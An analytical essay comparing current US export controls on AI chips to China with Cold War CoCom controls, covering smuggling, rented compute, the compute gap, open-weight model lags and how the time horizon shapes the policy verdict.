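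Because China is more capable than the Soviet Union was, export controls also probably explain more of its shortfall. The Soviet Union would have lagged badly even under free trade, so CoCom probably caused only part of its lag. Without controls, China would probably have bought and built much more AI computing than it has. Controls can therefore deprive a capable country of more computing, even though such a country is harder to hold back.

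### Partners and other suppliers

CoCom's members often quarrelled, even though they were military allies against the Soviet Union and did at most 10% of their trade with the Soviet bloc. Today, China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and Germany and the Netherlands face no direct military threat from it. CoCom's decisions applied to every member at once, whereas the United States now negotiates with one government at a time. Lind and Mastanduno report that Chinese companies used the delay between the American announcement and the partners' own rules to stockpile deep ultraviolet lithography machines.

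Unlike most of its partners, the United States can apply its rules to foreign products made with American technology. It needs help from the Dutch and Japanese governments to control chipmaking tools, but much less help to control finished accelerators, because Nvidia, AMD and Google are American companies. The lesson about unreliable partners therefore applies mainly to tools, though the United States also needs help from the countries that smugglers ship chips through.

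South Korea withstood Japan's export controls because companies elsewhere could already fill its orders. China has Huawei, but Huawei's output is tiny compared with Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye (2026) attribute much of Huawei's difficulty in expanding to export controls in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* South Korea's other suppliers faced no such limit, so the country's quick recovery is a poor guide to China's prospects in AI computing. It is a better guide to the effect of restrictions on chipmaking chemicals and other inputs that several countries can supply.

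### The quantity needed and how fast it ages

Training a leading AI model takes far more than eight chips, whereas eight Toshiba milling machines could improve a submarine fleet. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to estimate that Huawei's flagship data center in Inner Mongolia could supply up to 286 megawatts to AI hardware, yet has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Memphis. Nobody could have found the Toshiba machines that way, so large AI sites should be easier to detect than most Cold War smuggling.

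But a small buyer, such as a weapons laboratory that needs a few hundred chips, can probably still get them, much as its predecessors got American computers in the 1990s. China's nuclear weapons academy bought advanced Intel and Nvidia chips that were sold openly on the shopping site Taobao, according to a *Wall Street Journal* review that Lind and Mastanduno cite.

Smuggling can also supply a substantial share of a country's computing capacity. Camba cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024, or 6–10% of its AI computing capacity, and considers this too little to make up the shortfall. Epoch AI later estimated that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total capacity through 2025, which weakens that conclusion.

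AI hardware ages quickly, which favours the controls. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that new computing capacity doubles about every nine months. If the world's total grows at that rate, 2.5-fold a year, a stockpile equal to 10% of it today will be 4% after one year and 1.6% after two. Smugglers therefore have to deliver more chips each year just to maintain China's share.

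A chip doesn't slow down as it ages, however. Aging matters to a country that wants to match the leader, but much less to one that needs a fixed amount of computing for a particular weapon. Lind and Mastanduno point out that the Soviet Union remained dangerous for decades with inferior technology.

### Renting computing power

A Chinese AI company can train a model on chips that stay in Malaysia, whereas a Soviet shipyard needed the milling machines on its own floor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, or BIS (2026), says the 2026 rule on remote access was meant to treat rented computing more like physical shipments. By a week after the rule took effect, the US government had also put export restrictions on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, and on six other firms in Southeast Asia.

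For rented chips, the payment network SWIFT is a closer analogy than CoCom, because a data center operator, like SWIFT, can watch its customers and cut them off overnight. A seller has no such control over a chip that has been smuggled into China. The operator's control is the best argument for letting Chinese companies rent American chips under supervision. The analogy is imperfect because SWIFT's customers had no easy alternative, whereas Chinese companies can use what they earn with rented chips to buy from Huawei. They also keep the models they train on rented chips after the rental ends.

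### Commercial demand

In the 1990s, commercial demand undermined export limits on computer speed by making fast machines too common to track. AI accelerators also sell in the millions, but most go to a few very large buyers, so officials have a better chance of finding out where most of the chips went. A fixed limit will still become outdated as chips improve.

Demand also pays for the next generation of hardware, and the United States has a large advantage over China here. Brookings compares Alibaba's plan to invest $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year, which is about nine times as much per company per year. China is still better placed than the Soviet Union was, because the Soviet Union had no large commercial market for computers.

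Some of this difference would exist without the controls. Chan testified to Congress that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because of both export controls and limited capital. An analyst who attributes the whole difference to the controls will overestimate their effect.

### Whether less compute means weaker AI

Estimates of the American advantage over China in AI computing power cluster between seven and nine to one. Bogaart and colleagues find that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one.

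The gap in AI model quality is much smaller. Researchers usually measure it by comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which people can use only through the company that owns them. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so this comparison roughly measures the gap between the two countries.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier.

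The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. If a company released a new model every four months, each one 64 days behind at release, its average lag would be about four months. Epoch AI found the same average on its own index for the first part of 2026.

Other tests show a longer lag. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity skills was six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. That was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier put the gap in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

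These lags are shorter than the gap in computing power would suggest. Suppose a model's ability depends only on its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms. If a leading company's combined total grows by a factor G each year, and a follower has the same algorithms but r times less computing power, the follower's lag in years is

ln(r) / ln(G)

Training compute for leading models has grown about 5-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with one-seventh of the leader's computing power would be 14 months behind. Including better algorithms raises growth to about 10.7-fold a year and cuts the lag to ten months, because the same shortage equals fewer months of progress when progress is faster. Ten months is still longer than the three to seven that most of these tests find.

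Part of the answer is that a company trains a model on only some of its country's chips. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls have much less effect on a single training run than on a whole AI industry. If Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, it is equivalent to about 105,000 H100s. At 40% of those chips' 16-bit speed, the site could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest known by early 2026, in about 140 days. Huawei's customers would have to give the whole site to that run, but a country with far less computing power could still train a very large model.

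Better algorithms could explain more of the difference. Under the same assumptions, a Chinese company whose algorithms were twice as efficient would be six months behind instead of ten. Moonshot attributes the gains of its earlier Kimi K3 mainly to changes in the model's design. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so Moonshot narrowed the gap without building a new model from scratch. Lind and Mastanduno suggest that a shortage of chips encourages this kind of work. But American companies can use their extra chips to test more ideas.

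Another possibility is distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one, which lets a follower benefit from research it didn't pay for. Moonshot denies that K3 was a copy of this kind. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that K3.1 Pro disproves the theory that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation, because it improved after American companies strengthened their defences. This evidence is weak, since outsiders don't know how well the defences work and the underlying model was already several months old, but it does count against the strongest version of the theory.

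Smuggled and rented chips also make the computing gap look larger than it is, because a count of legal shipments to China leaves them out. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that Washington and the American AI companies moved against smuggling, renting and distillation at the same time, in November 2026, and imagines the American lead growing to nine months. If it does, it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered most. If the lead is still three or four months in late 2027, better algorithms will become a much more convincing explanation for why it is so short.

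### What the capability gap leaves out

Public models understate what the leading companies have. Raschka notes that these companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Chinese companies can hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than public models suggest. But companies with more computing power can more easily keep a strong model for their own research.

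The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on benchmarks with public questions, but by eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make a lagging model look closer to the leader than it is.

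A benchmark score also doesn't show how many people a company can serve. If the United States and China had equally good models but the United States had seven times the computing power, it could run roughly seven AI agents for every one in China. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed models could pull further ahead by learning directly from their users' feedback. A company without enough chips to serve many customers could then also have less data for training.

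The gap matters little for some purposes. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, despite its lag in cybersecurity, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. A government worried about a particular dangerous ability needs to know when a rival will reach it, and a general lead of several months may not help much after that.

### How the time horizon changes the verdict

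The value of a delay depends on how fast AI improves during it. If controls put China a year behind and AI keeps improving at today's pace, the United States gains a lead of one year's progress. If AI improves three times as fast, the same delay gives it a lead of three years' progress at today's pace. Lind and Mastanduno mainly warn that controls weaken over time, which is a serious objection if the contest lasts for decades but matters much less if the next two or three years are decisive.

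The main issue is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes two camps. Anthropic and others expect self-improvement to give the leader a large, lasting advantage soon, so they want tight controls now. Jensen Huang, who resigned from Nvidia in November 2026, and others see it as another step in ordinary progress and expect controls mainly to speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. Both companies have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with Chinese models and Nvidia wants to sell chips in China.

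Faster progress alone doesn't settle the argument in Anthropic's favour, because it shortens the lead that a given advantage in computing power provides. By the formula above, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of ten months when the combined total grows 10.7-fold a year, but only five months if it grows 100-fold. The case for a decisive lead also assumes that the country with more chips improves its AI faster. Parrack argues that it will, because AI systems can do research and more chips can run more of them. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies had equal shares of a nine-to-one advantage, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a fully pooled China.

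Rhodium Group also estimated the ratio of US to Chinese computing power in 2030 under two policies. Under the first, Chinese companies could rent chips from American cloud companies. Under the second, the US government would strictly enforce controls on smuggling and remote access and stop licensing H200 sales.

| Policy | If Chinese chip production grows slowly | If it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
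| Supervised renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement looks better in both columns, but its critics argue that it makes fast growth in Chinese production more likely. In the worst case for the controls, where strict enforcement causes fast growth that renting would have prevented, the American advantage in 2030 would be five times under either policy. Strict enforcement would still give the United States a larger lead before then, at 12 times in 2027 compared with a peak of 7 times under renting. But after 2030, China would have a much stronger chip industry than under renting. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the late 2020s or the 2030s matter more, which we can't determine from chip history.

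### Which forecasting failures could recur

The same test works for forecasts. Clock speeds stopped rising because engineers could no longer lower the voltage. AI accelerators avoid much of that problem by using thousands of slower cores, so that failure is unlikely to recur. But advertised chip speeds could also stop rising, because the gains from shorter number formats are running out.

The memory wall is a better match, because accelerators already spend much of their time waiting for data. But forecasters could now make the opposite error. If the capacity to run AI models keeps growing faster than FLOP/s, a forecaster who counts only operations will underestimate how many users future systems can serve.

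Training compute grew very fast before 2018, starting from small budgets. Growth is slower today, and spending has far less room to rise. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts American technology companies' spending on computing clusters at $670 billion in 2026, about 2% of GDP, so a tenfold increase would bring it to about a fifth of GDP.

Forecasters could also repeat the mistake of treating a roadmap as data. In September 2026 Huawei presented a faster version of its chip roadmap, with more computing power per chip and many more chips in each system. Clock-speed roadmaps and China's self-sufficiency targets were far too optimistic when they described what an industry hoped to achieve. Huawei also has a reason to publish ambitious dates, because customers who believe them may wait for its chips. Huawei's chip shipments and the supply of HBM for those chips are better evidence of how much computing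 power China will have.
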